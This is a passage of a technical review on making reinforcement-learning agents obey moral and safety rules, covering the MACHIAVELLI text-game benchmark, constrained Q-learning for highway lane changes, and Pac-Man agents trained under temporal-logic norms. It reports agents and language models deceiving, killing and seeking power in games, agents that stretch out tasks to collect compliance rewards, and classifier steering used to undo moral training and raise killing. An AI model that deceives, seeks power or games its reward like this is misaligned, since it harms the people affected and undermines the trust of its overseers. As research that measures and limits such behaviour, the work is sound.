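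In the 2023 results, summarised in the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained without the conscience were the best at achieving their goals but behaved worst. Swoboda and Lauwaert compared the published scores and found that the conscience improved behaviour on ten of the thirteen types of violation but worsened it on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the everyday moral judgements used to train the conscience did not clearly mark white lies as wrong.

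Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained both agents again for *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, using ten of the 30 test games. They excluded two very long games and selected games that covered the various violations well. This time the conscience reduced all ten types of violation measured. Deception fell from 142 to 98 and trespassing from 197 to 102, so the weakness found in 2023 did not recur in these games.

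### Mixing in classifiers at the moment of choice

Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent unchanged and intervenes only when the agent chooses an action. It is a form of policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed as a way to use human feedback as direct labels on the policy instead of converting it into rewards. Mujtaba and colleagues use classifiers in place of human trainers.

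Mujtaba and colleagues trained 15 classifiers, one for each of the ten violations and four forms of power, and one for disutility. Each is a copy of ModernBERT, a fairly small language model, fine-tuned on pairs of a scene and an action from games outside the test set. They discarded pairs on which the human labellers disagreed, then balanced the data so that each classifier was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

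On the test games, the classifiers detected 89.6 per cent of positive cases on average, but they also raised many false alarms. Only about a hundred examples involved killing, compared with nearly 20,000 that did not, and the reported scores imply that about one in nine actions flagged as killing was correctly flagged. The fairness classifier was the least accurate, at 67 per cent.

To reduce one kind of violation, the method gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−C(a)), where C(a) is the classifier's score for that action. If there are several targets, it averages their probabilities with equal weight. It then mixes the result with the trained agent's probabilities, which are proportional to e^Q:

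π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

The formula amounts to the agent following the classifier in a random fraction α of scenes and its training in the rest.

Suppose the trained agent would shoot Renfrew with a probability of 90 per cent. At α = 0.5, mixing cannot reduce that probability below 45 per cent, even if the classifier gives shooting him a probability of zero. In a harmless scene with three actions, suppose the agent takes the best one 90 per cent of the time. The classifier gives each action a probability of one third, so mixing reduces that figure to 62 per cent. Mixing can therefore lower the agent's score even in scenes that involve no moral choice. The artificial conscience does not change the Q-values if no action exceeds a threshold.

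### Similar violations, very different scores

The table shows averages over the ten games. The last column divides the points lost, relative to the reward-only agent, by the reduction in total violations.

| Agent | Points (%) | Total violations | Power | Points lost per 10 fewer violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 | – |
| Conscience in training | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 | 0.4 |
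| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 | 1.9 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 2.3 |
| Steered, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 89.9 | 2.5 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 2.6 |
| Conscience, then steered, α = 0.2 | 18.3 | 104.0 | 101.0 | 2.0 |
| Conscience, then steered, α = 0.8 | 13.3 | 96.4 | 90.6 | 2.5 |

The conscience removed about nine tenths of the reward-only agent's violations beyond those of random play. It lowered the agent's score by 2 points and its achievements from 14.0 to 13.5. Most of the reward-only agent's extra harm was therefore unnecessary for its score.

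Mujtaba and colleagues present their method as better aligned than the conscience, and it does produce fewer violations from α = 0.4 upwards. But the additional reduction comes with a large drop in score. Compared with the conscience, steering at α = 0.5 avoids another 5.6 violations on the normalised scale and scores 12 points lower. At α = 1, the agent scores no better than random play.

The comparison at α = 0.2 separates the two parts of the performance lost to compliance. The steered agent and the conscience agent have almost the same violation total, but the steered agent scores 8.5 points less. Those points, which are most of the 10.5 that steering loses at this setting, are not forgone reward, because the conscience agent earned them with no more violations.

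Steering the conscience agent was even less efficient. At α = 0.2, the agent lost another 9.4 points and its total violations fell by only 1.7. By α = 0.8, it was hardly distinguishable from a steered agent without a conscience.

These averages come from only ten games, which differ greatly. For instance, the reward-only agent's score for killing averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190, so a few games may account for much of the difference. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing under steering were not statistically significant.

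### Steering towards harm

Mujtaba and colleagues also used the classifiers in reverse, to make agents commit more violations. They wanted to show that the method can undo earlier moral training. This experiment also helps explain why steering lowers the score so much.

| Reward-only agent | Points (%) | Total violations | Killing, when targeted | Deception, when targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 29.7 | 162.1 | 162 | 142 |
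| Away from harm, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 104 | 92 |
| Towards harm, α = 0.2 | 19.3 | 107.8 | 117 | 111 |
| Away from harm, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 74 | 71 |
| Towards harm, α = 0.8 | 14.4 | 109.8 | 144 | 159 |

At α = 0.2, the agent lost about 10 points whether the classifiers steered it towards harm or away from it. Total violations fell by 54 even when they steered it towards harm. Most of the apparent moral improvement at this setting must therefore come from disrupting the trained policy, which moves both points and violations closer to those of a random player. A control that mixed in equal probabilities for all actions would measure this effect directly.

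Disruption could easily be this damaging in a long game. If a puzzle takes ten correct choices in a row, an agent at α = 0.2 has an 11 per cent chance of making all ten without the classifier intervening, though the classifier's choice may sometimes match the agent's.

The classifiers influence the behaviour they target, especially at high α. At α = 0.8, the score for killing was 74 when the classifiers discouraged killing and 144 when they encouraged it.

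### Retraining, adjustment and foresight

Steering is much easier to change than an artificial conscience. Each agent needs several hours of training per game, which is why Mujtaba and colleagues used only ten games, and a designer who wants a stricter conscience has to train every agent again. Steering uses the same classifiers for all the games, and the designer can change α or the targeted violation between scenes. It still requires a trained agent, and the classifiers have to score every available action during play.

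This flexibility also makes moral training easy to undo. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the conscience agent towards killing at α = 0.8, its score for killing rose from 102 to 163, about the level of the agent trained on reward alone. They see this as useful if the original training instilled the wrong values, but the conscience therefore gives little protection against a person who controls the deployed agent's choices. The reversed agents averaged 14.6 points and did not regain the points they had lost.

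The conscience has an advantage in planning because the agent can learn which routes still earn points after the conscience's deductions. A steered agent hasn't learned this. Like the agent in the shortcut example that received a filter only after training, it may work towards an achievement that the classifiers then prevent it from completing. The classifiers rate only the actions in the current scene, so they cannot steer the agent away from a later scene in which every option is harmful.

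Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) add some foresight in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They also leave the trained agent unchanged, but train a separate critic to estimate how each action will affect fairness over the rest of the episode. The critic learns from recordings of the agent's play with some random moves added. In their method,

π′(a) ∝ P_base(a) × e^(λ F(a))

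where F(a) is the critic's standardised score for an action and λ the strength of the steering. Multiplication can make an action's probability almost zero, which a mixture cannot do unless α is close to 1.

They tested the method on DQN, PPO and A2C, another algorithm that trains a policy directly. In one task, the agent manages sea otters and the abalones they eat, and is rewarded for the numbers of both. The steered agents kept the two populations more balanced than ordinary agents or agents retrained for fairness did, and still earned a competitive total reward.

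In a harvesting game with four crops, the method did little for the most neglected crop:

| Agent | Total reward | Reward from the least-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO, steered | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO, retrained for fairness | 483 | 52.12 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN, steered | 639 | 0.22 |
| DQN, retrained for fairness | 619 | 0.05 |

Steering raised the total reward for both learners, but only the retrained PPO agent harvested a substantial amount of every crop, and its total reward fell by 31 per cent. Retraining did not have this effect on the DQN. Steering had a weak effect, possibly because the critic predicts what will happen if the old agent carries on much as before. If that agent never tends a crop, the critic has little evidence of what tending it would achieve.

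### When one wrong replaces another

Most of Mujtaba and colleagues' steered agents target a single kind of violation. At α = 1, the targeted violation fell to between 47 and 90, depending on its kind, but the average total was still 94.7. An "oracle" agent that used the true labels reduced its target to between 16 and 44, but the total only to 82.3. The low scores for killing, stealing and deception therefore come from different agents.

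Mujtaba and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the scores of their steered and oracle agents, and found that killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. An agent steered away from one of these violations may therefore commit fewer of the others too. The correlations follow partly from the definitions, since every killing also counts as physical harm.

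Deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction from killing, physical and non-physical harm, and power-seeking. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the games often offer a milder wrong as an alternative to a serious one. If the only ways past a guard are to kill him or lie to him, for example, an agent steered away from killing will lie more often. Steering it away from lying could make it kill instead, which is worse, but the total counts each as one violation.

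Targeting two types of violation at once is one way to limit such substitutions. Mujtaba and colleagues tried this with pairs drawn from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm. At α = 0.5, total violations averaged 96.8, compared with 100.1 for a single target, and points fell from 15.6 to 14.1. Their method weights both targets equally, so it cannot give killing more weight than lying.

### Language models since 2023

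In the original benchmark, Pan and colleagues also tested language models without training them on the games. *AI Deception* reports that GPT-4 showed a sharp trade-off in 2023 between achieving its goals and behaving ethically. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that a prompt asking GPT-4 to be altruistic and honest improved its behaviour on every measure except deception, which became marginally worse. It behaved best when Pan and colleagues also told it not to pursue achievements. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reported that a language model behaved less immorally and sought less power after its internal representations were altered, while earning about as much game reward as the unaltered model.

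Mujtaba and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the much smaller LLaMA 2 7B in their 2025 comparison. LLaMA earned 12.8 per cent of the points, barely more than random play. An ethical prompt reduced its total violations from 103.6 to 97.0 and lowered its score by less than half a point. The Q-learning agents had an advantage because they trained for 50,000 steps on each game, enough for at least several hundred playthroughs, while the language models had no practice and saw only the current scene.

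Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 as the relevant comparison. In June 2026, Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* reported scores for all 30 test games, again with random play set to 100:

| Model | Achievements | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.4 | 92.1 | 99.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 121.8 | 93.5 | 101.1 |

Sonnet 4.6 unlocked more achievements than Haiku 4.5 and committed slightly fewer violations. On the same scale, the reward-only Q-learning agent of 2025 would score about 210 for achievements in its ten games, so practice on a game still seems to matter more than general ability. The models again saw no history of earlier scenes. Each played every game only once, so small differences are unreliable. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* also reports that Sonnet spied more than a random player.

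## Highway driving: removing forbidden actions from the learning target

In the shortcut example, leaving the forbidden step out of the learning target stopped the filtered agent from getting stuck. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) applied this remedy to self-driving cars in *Interpretable Multi Time-scale Constraints in Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Their method, which other researchers cite as deep constrained Q-learning, requires no penalty tuning because it uses no penalties. It enforces rules about safety and road manners, but it would work for any rule that a program can check.

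### One change to the update

The designer writes each rule as a test on a state and an action, with a limit that the result must not exceed. An action is allowed if it passes every test, and S(s) stands for the set of actions allowed in state s. The ordinary Q-learning update takes its maximum over all actions, whereas the constrained one takes it only over the actions a′ in S(s′):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ), with a′ in S(s′)

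The constrained agent takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. It therefore has an action filter too, but its Q-values already reflect the filter.

Earlier DQN driving agents used only the filter. In *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018) trained a DQN to choose lane changes on a simulated highway and used formal verification to block unsafe ones. Two of these researchers also worked on the 2020 paper, which argues that such a filter can leave the agent with a worse policy than the rules require.

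### A branch that looks better than it is

Kalweit and colleagues show this with a small decision tree. One branch later splits into a path that has a return of 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and a safe path with a return of 0.5. Another branch is safe throughout and has a return of 1. The safety check looks only two steps ahead, so it does not detect the unsafe state from the starting state.

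| Agent | Value it assigns to the branch that splits | Value it assigns to the safe branch | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2 | 1 | 2, through the unsafe state |
| Filter when acting | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Constraint in the target | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The filtered agent enters the first branch because it has learned a Q-value of 2 for it. The filter then blocks the unsafe path, leaving only the path worth 0.5. The constrained update excludes the unsafe path from the maximum at the split, so the agent learns a value of 0.5 for the first branch and takes the other branch.

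Any agent that obeys the rule loses at least 1 here (2 minus 1), which is forgone reward. The filtered agent loses another 0.5, which is learning loss. A filter that looked further ahead would not necessarily help, because entering the first branch still leaves the agent a safe but poor way out.

If forbidden actions are filtered out only when the agent acts, its Q-values include rewards it will never be allowed to collect. The error is small if the blocked action and its best substitute lead to nearly the same future, but large if an early choice commits the agent to a route where most of the reward comes from forbidden actions. The problem also arises because Q-learning's target takes the maximum over all actions, including forbidden ones. SARSA would largely avoid it if the filter were active throughout training, since its target uses the action the agent actually takes next.

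Kalweit and colleagues prove that a related procedure reaches the best deterministic policy the constraints allow. The procedure alternates between calculating a policy's values and improving the policy within the constraints. The proof does not cover a neural network that learns from samples, and they test that case by experiment.

### Three rules for changing lanes

The experiments use the traffic simulator SUMO. Every two seconds, the agent keeps its lane or moves one lane to the left or right. A conventional controller handles acceleration and keeps a safe distance from the car in front. The reward depends only on speed:

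r = 1 − |current speed − desired speed| / desired speed

The agent must obey three rules:

- Safety: it may not make a lane change that SUMO's safety module rejects, or leave the road.
- Keeping right: it must move right if, at its desired speed, it would take at least 10 seconds to reach the next car in both its own lane and the lane to the right. It may not move left if its own lane and the left lane are both clear by the same measure.
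- Comfort: it may make at most two lane changes in 10 seconds.

The first two rules depend only on the present state and action. The third depends on what the agent will do next, so the network also learns to predict lane changes. Let j be 1 if the agent changes lanes now and 0 otherwise. The predicted number of lane changes over the next h decisions is

J₁(s, a) = j, and J_h(s, a) = j + J_(h−1)(s′, a*) for larger h

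where a* is the allowed action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Five decisions cover 10 seconds, so the rule allows an action only if J₅ is at most 2. If the agent expects 1.3 lane changes in the four decisions after this one, for example, another change now would bring the total to 2.3 and is forbidden.

The prediction stops after five decisions and needs no discounting, which keeps the limit easy to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lane change four decisions away would count as only 0.66 of one, while changes long after the 10 seconds would still add to the total. The designer still has to choose the limit and the time span, but can state both in terms a passenger would understand, whereas a penalty per lane change has to be set in units of reward.

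Kalweit and colleagues also tried a comfort rule that allows optional lane changes only if the agent expects to gain at least 0.25 metres per second over the same five decisions, and they report equivalent behaviour.

### Penalties, filters and constrained targets

All the agents learned from the same 500,000 transitions, recorded from a controller that changed lanes at random and obeyed the safety rule but not the other two. Q-learning can learn about one policy from the actions of another, so the constrained agent could learn to obey rules that the controller broke.

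One comparison agent's reward included penalties for changing lanes and for driving in lanes further to the left. Another's loss function included penalties for violations. Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of penalty weights for each. Both kinds of agent either drove fast and committed many violations or drove slowly and committed few. For the final comparison, the researchers chose the combination that produced the fewest violations without reducing the agent to driving straight ahead. A third agent was an ordinary DQN with a filter that applied all the rules when the agent chose actions.

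They tested the agents in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles, with ten training runs for each method, and plotted speeds and violation counts. The constrained agent drove close to its desired speed and varied least between runs. The agents trained with penalties were slower or committed far more violations, and their results were inconsistent. The filtered agent did worst because it never changed lanes.

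Kalweit and colleagues report that only the constrained agent satisfied every rule at every step, but they judged comfort by the predicted number of lane changes. The actual number exceeded the limit in 3.1 per cent of decisions on average, from 4.3 per cent with 40 vehicles to 1.8 per cent with 80. A constraint in the learning target is only as strict as the test used to identify forbidden actions. The safety and keep-right tests are exact calculations, whereas the comfort test is a learned estimate.

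The comparison with penalties is not entirely fair. The reward penalty increased with each lane further left, even while the agent was overtaking legally, whereas the keep-right rule applies only when there is room to move over. A penalty only for breaking the rule might have slowed the agent less. Kalweit and colleagues also did not include an agent free of the keep-right and comfort rules in the final comparison, so the speed the constrained agent lost by obeying them is unknown.

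The filtered agent never changed lanes, although the tree example suggests that it should only have taken a poorer route. One possible explanation is that its Q-values favoured frequent lane changes, which the reward did not penalise. If the predicted number of changes was then always above two, the comfort rule would have blocked every change. The training data also contained no unsafe lane changes, so the filtered agent's targets included guesses about actions it had never seen.

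### Learning from recorded traffic

Kalweit and colleagues also trained the constrained agent on the HighD dataset, 147 hours of German motorway traffic filmed from above. They extracted the five seconds before and after each lane change and treated the car changing lanes as the agent. This gave them about 20,000 transitions, including about 5,000 lane changes.

They then tested this agent in SUMO. With 20 to 40 vehicles it performed as well as the agent trained in simulation, but with 50 or more the gap between them was larger. It still did better than the filtered agent, which had trained in the simulator itself.

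These recordings show only how traffic responds to a lane change, so even drivers who ignore the keep-right rule can provide useful training data. The written rules determine which changes are allowed, whereas in Wu and Lin's ethics shaping the norms come from the data.

### Safer drivers and missed exits

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained DQN drivers in the CARLA simulator to choose whether to speed up, slow down, hold their speed or change lanes. Their system has up to 11 networks. The main one chooses among all four actions, and the others choose among three or two. If a safety table forbids the main network's choice, a network trained without that action chooses another, and this repeats until the table allows the choice.

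Each network's learning target takes the maximum over that network's own fixed list of actions. The constrained update is similar, but it takes the maximum over the set of safe actions, which changes from state to state.

The table below gives percentages of test episodes. In the hostile traffic, neighbouring cars sometimes force their way into the agent's lane. The "filter when acting" agent uses the method of Mirchevska and colleagues: of the actions that pass the safety test, it takes the one with the highest Q-value.

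| Agent | No collision, ordinary traffic | No collision, hostile traffic | No collision, leaving the motorway | Exit taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 8.6 | 5.0 | 62.1 | 0.0 |
| DQN with Lagrangian penalty | 96.9 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Filter when acting | 100 | 38.0 | 99.7 | 42.3 |
| Filter with refined rules | 100 | 87.5 | 99.4 | 50.2 |
| Several networks | 100 | 92.9 | 100 | 80.2 |

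With only a filter, the agent had no collisions in ordinary two-lane traffic, and its average reward was 213, slightly below the full system's 218. In hostile traffic the full system was much safer, but most of the improvement came from refining the rules. The refinements, which include handling for cars that straddle two lanes, raised the collision-free rate from 38.0 to 87.5 per cent without the additional networks.

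The exit task is closer to the tree example, because a driver must move into the right lane well before the turn-off. All three agents that used the safety test avoided nearly all collisions, but the two with only a filter missed the exit in about 58 and 50 per cent of episodes. The full system took the exit in 80.2 per cent of episodes, so most of the filtered agents' missed exits were not needed for safety. The full system also used a different reward, which may explain part of the difference.

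Compliance improved task performance in these experiments. A crash ends the episode, so a driver has to be safe to earn much reward. Many moral rules forbid actions that would earn more reward, as the keep-right rule does when the left lane is faster. The plain DQN would be harder to outperform under such rules.

### Deciding which actions are safe

Removing forbidden actions from the learning target requires a test that can determine whether each action is forbidden in any next state the agent samples during training. Yan and colleagues' test calculates whether the agent could stop in time if the car in front braked as hard as possible, and makes a similar calculation for the cars behind and in the next lane. It uses these cars' exact positions and speeds from the simulator, but a real car would have to estimate them.

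Looking further ahead makes the test take longer to compute. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter for a simulated highway that keeps cars 20 metres apart with no risk of failure at any point in the future. Computing it took 0.1 seconds for two lanes and a fixed speed, but 50 seconds for three lanes and a variable speed.

Some traffic rules are less precise. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a DQN variant with a filter that prevents the agent from overtaking on the right or cutting off faster traffic. The filter uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. It also made the agent learn faster, since the agent did not spend time trying forbidden manoeuvres.

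### When nothing is allowed

The constrained maximum is also defined only if every state has at least one allowed action. In Kalweit and colleagues' task, keeping the lane always satisfies the safety rule because the conventional controller maintains the distance to the car ahead. If the keep-right rule requires a lane change that the safety rule forbids, the safety rule takes priority.

Yan and colleagues' safety table also always permits at least one action, but that action may not be safe. If the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the next lane is blocked, the only permitted action is to hold the current speed. Some scenes in MACHIAVELLI likewise offer only harmful options, so a designer would need to rank harms as well as list forbidden acts.

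Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, states the requirement formally, assuming that every state has at least one action that keeps the risk below the current limit. His filter replaces a rejected action with the one with the lowest predicted risk. Adding the filter to a trained DQN reduced the average collision rate in four driving tasks from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. In the most changeable merging traffic, the rate fell only from 2.5 to 2.0 per cent.

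Tomashevskiy did not measure how much task reward the filter cost, but derived an upper limit for the loss:

η Δ / (1 − γ)

Here η is the highest probability that the filter intervenes at any step, and Δ is the most that an intervention can change the reward at that step. If η is 0.05, Δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.5. But the proof assumes that the filtered and unfiltered agents earn the same reward whenever the filter does not intervene. In the tree example, a single intervention sends the agent down a different path and changes its later rewards, so the limit does not apply to the kind of loss Kalweit and colleagues identified.

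Another possible fallback is to give up the task, and the effect on performance is easier to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) trained agents to join a platoon, a convoy of automated vehicles driving close together. A filter blocked any lane change that would leave less than two seconds to a collision at current speeds. In four settings with heavy traffic in the platoon's lane, the filtered DQN had no collisions, joined the platoon in 91.6 to 93.7 per cent of cases, and abandoned the attempt in another 6.1 to 8.3 per cent.

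Some of the abandoned attempts would have ended in a crash, and others would have succeeded with a dangerously small gap. Forbidding the second kind lowers the success rate, but an agent trained with the filter applied to its learning targets might have learned to wait for a larger gap instead of giving up. Yin and colleagues did not test this.

They did compare the filter with penalties for small gaps, and the better choice depended on the learner. In the same heavy traffic, the success rate of a DQN trained with penalties fell below 90 per cent, mainly because it joined in the wrong place or not at all. PPO with penalties succeeded more than 97.5 per cent of the time at every traffic level and collided in under 1 per cent of cases. With the filter, PPO had almost no collisions in heavy traffic, but its success rate was between 94.4 and 96.9 per cent.

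## Pac-Man under written norms

The highway rules seldom clashed, and the safety rule took priority when they did. Laws and moral codes also contain exceptions, deadlines, duties that conflict, and duties that apply only after someone has broken another one. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) wrote norms of all these kinds for the arcade game Pac-Man and used penalties to train DQN and PPO agents to follow them. Because the game's maximum score is easy to calculate, their results also let us roughly divide the drop in performance into forgone reward and learning loss.

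### Leaving the ghosts alone

Pac-Man moves through a maze and wins by eating all the food pellets before either of two ghosts catches it. Eating a power pellet briefly scares the ghosts, and Pac-Man can eat them while they are scared. Each food pellet earns 10 points, each ghost 200 and a win 500. Pac-Man loses 1 point for every step and 500 if a ghost catches it, which ends the game.

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) made Pac-Man a test of machine ethics by treating it as wrong to eat ghosts. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) remarks that Pac-Man's behaviour here is presumably ethical only in that it eats no ghosts. The rule is useful for experiments because it forbids an action that earns points.

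Noothigattu and colleagues used Q-learning with a weighted sum of hand-chosen features rather than a DQN. Their agent had to infer the rule against eating ghosts from examples, which came from a program instead of people. The program had trained with a penalty of 1,000 per ghost and made a random move 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function from 100 of its games, and this function strongly penalised eating ghosts. An agent trained on it ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game.

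| Agent | Average score | Upper limit on score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game's points | 1,676 | 2,170 | 494 |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 1,269 | 1,370 | 101 |

The rule takes away up to 800 points, but the average score fell by only 407 because the unconstrained agent averaged 494 points below its maximum possible score, while the constrained agent averaged only 101 below its own (800 + 101 − 494 = 407).

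Noothigattu and colleagues then trained a third component to choose, at each step, which of the two agents to follow. A weight λ between 0 and 1 set the importance of the inferred rule. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. The shortcut example has a similar threshold.

At moderate values of λ, the system followed the points-trained agent until a ghost was scared, then the constrained agent until the effect wore off. This is sensible because Pac-Man can only eat scared ghosts. But the points-trained agent's Q-values still include points for ghosts that the system will not let it eat, so it may detour to a power pellet for no benefit. A filter added after training has the same weakness.

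### From a norm to a penalty

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give their agents explicit rules instead of examples. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The formula describes a violation, not good conduct:

- Eat no ghosts: *eventually, Pac-Man eats a ghost.*
- Do A whenever B is true: *eventually, B is true and Pac-Man does not do A.*
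- Eat a ghost early: *eventually, the score is 0, and from then on Pac-Man eats no ghost until the score reaches 100.*

Temporal logic can only describe what happens, so the penalty attached to the formula creates the obligation. The logician Alan Ross Anderson similarly proposed in 1958 that being obliged to do something means that failing to do it brings a sanction.

A program converts each formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states during the game. For the early-ghost norm, three states are enough: no duty pending, duty pending, and violated. The duty becomes pending at the start of the game. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, the automaton returns to "no duty pending", but if the score reaches 100 first, it moves to "violated".

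The agent needs to know the automaton's state because two identical positions in the maze can carry different duties, depending on whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost. Without it, the Markov condition would fail and the agent could not predict the penalty. The network therefore receives one extra input per automaton state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. Two norms with three states each could make a Q-table nine times larger, but they add only six inputs to a network.

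The reward at each step becomes

R′ = R − Σ rᵢ

where R is the game's own reward and the sum runs over the norms that Pac-Man violates at that step, each with its own penalty rᵢ. After a violation of any of the Pac-Man norms, the automaton returns to its initial state, so eating three forbidden ghosts incurs three penalties. Without this reset, every ghost after the first would be free of penalty.

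A permission works as a reward that cancels a penalty. If Pac-Man loses r for eating any ghost and gets r back for eating a blue one, it keeps the full 200 points for the blue ghost.

### Why compliance should not earn a reward

This method is called a normative restraining bolt, after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues published in 2019, rewards the agent for satisfying a formula. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced the reward with a penalty for violations, because agents rewarded for compliance tended to prolong the task.

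Rewarding compliance is a problem because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm doesn't apply. A merchant who is forbidden to cut down trees complies, and so earns a reward, at every step spent away from trees. In the paper's example, the merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market, earning 50 for each item gathered and 100 for each one delivered. Bandits attack on the way. The merchant can fight them and move on, or keep trying to escape without success until the episode ends after 15 attempts, with a loss of 50.

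With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for compliance must exceed 103.1 per step to make the merchant leave the tree alone. But above 60.0, the merchant earns more by staying with the bandits and collecting the reward than by going to market, so no reward can produce the desired behaviour.

A penalty for cutting the tree must also exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit in this example. The merchant can avoid the penalty either by staying with the bandits or by walking past the tree and selling the ore, and only selling the ore earns anything.

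Separate penalties also let a designer impose a duty that applies after a breach, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation. In another of the 2024 examples, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas but must surrender its goods if attacked in one. If a single formula combined these requirements, entering a dangerous area would already violate it, and the agent would then have no reason to surrender the goods. With two penalties, the agent can still avoid one by surrendering them. The merchant learned by tabular Q-learning.

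### Six sets of norms

The 2026 experiments use a maze of 5 by 18 squares with 55 food pellets, two power pellets, and one blue and one orange ghost, which wander at random. Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms into six sets. The norms are a ban on eating ghosts, permission to eat blue ghosts, a duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and a duty to pause for one turn after eating a ghost. When the duty to eat a ghost early conflicts with the ban, the duty takes priority.

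The main agents receive 83 numbers describing the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food, along with the states of the automata. Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 agents for each set of norms and tested each one in 10,000 games. All columns except the last describe the DQN. "Forbidden ghosts" are those that the norms in that row forbid Pac-Man to eat, including the one he has to eat when the early duty and the ban conflict.

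| Norms | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Early duty missed (% of games) | Games won (%) | Score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84 | 1,490 | 1,498 |
| No ghosts | 0.009 | – | 93 | 869 | 839 |
| Blue ghosts only | 0.05 | – | 90 | 1,214 | 963 |
| Early ghost | – | 12 | 82 | 1,438 | 1,441 |
| Early ghost and no ghosts | 0.09 | 41 | 18 | 44 | 909 |
| Early ghost and blue ghosts only | 0.21 | 17 | 89 | 1,223 | 1,194 |
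| Early ghost, no ghosts, pause after a breach | 0.86 | 12 | 77 | 856 | 1,030 |

Without norms, the DQN ate 3.71 ghosts per game, close to the maximum of four. It would have missed the early duty in 65 per cent of games. The ban on eating ghosts reduced the number eaten by more than 99 per cent. The agent trained under this ban needed 2.5 million training steps, compared with 20 million for the unconstrained agent.

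The early duty alone lowered the score by 52 points, or about 3 per cent. Pac-Man can still eat every ghost under this duty, so it probably rules out few points, although he may have to take a less efficient route at the start. The duty was harder to learn than the ban. DQN needed 20 million steps to perform well, while PPO needed 10 million and failed to fulfil the duty in only 6 per cent of games.

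### What the ban on ghosts took away

Neufeld and colleagues do not divide the drop in score into forgone reward and learning loss, but their published averages and the rules of the game allow an estimate. The maximum score of 1,795 consists of 550 points for food, 500 for winning and 800 for eating each ghost twice, minus 55 for the steps. An agent that eats no ghosts can therefore score at most 995.

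| | No norms | No ghosts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on score | 1,795 | 995 | −800 |
| DQN's score | 1,490 | 869 | −621 |
| Share of the limit | 83% | 87% | |
| Points from ghosts | 742 | 2 | −740 |
| All other points | 748 | 867 | +119 |

The learning loss is therefore at most 995 − 869 = 126 points. The true loss is probably lower, because the limit assumes that Pac-Man eats a pellet at every step and never has to retrace its path or dodge a ghost. Almost all the points the constrained agent lost were ones the rule forbids it to earn.

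The constrained agent scored 740 fewer points from ghosts but 119 more elsewhere, so compliance lowered its score by only 621 points. Its win rate was 8.9 percentage points higher, and a win is worth 1,000 points more than being caught, so the extra wins may account for about 89 of the 119 points. It may have won more often because an agent hunting ghosts is sometimes still close to one when the power pellet wears off.

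The imperfect baseline also understates how much the rule lowers the score. Measured against an agent that scored the full 1,795, the DQN that ate no ghosts would have a cost of compliance of 926.

Allowing the DQN to eat blue ghosts restored 345 of the lost points. The upper limit on the score with two blue ghosts is 1,395, and the DQN again reached 87 per cent of it. It ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, which shows that it learned the exception as well as the ban.

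PPO ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, and its score was 251 points lower than the DQN's. The blue ghosts it missed account for 234 of those points. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart. Since the norms allowed PPO to eat blue ghosts, those 234 points are learning loss, even though PPO broke the rule less often than the DQN did.

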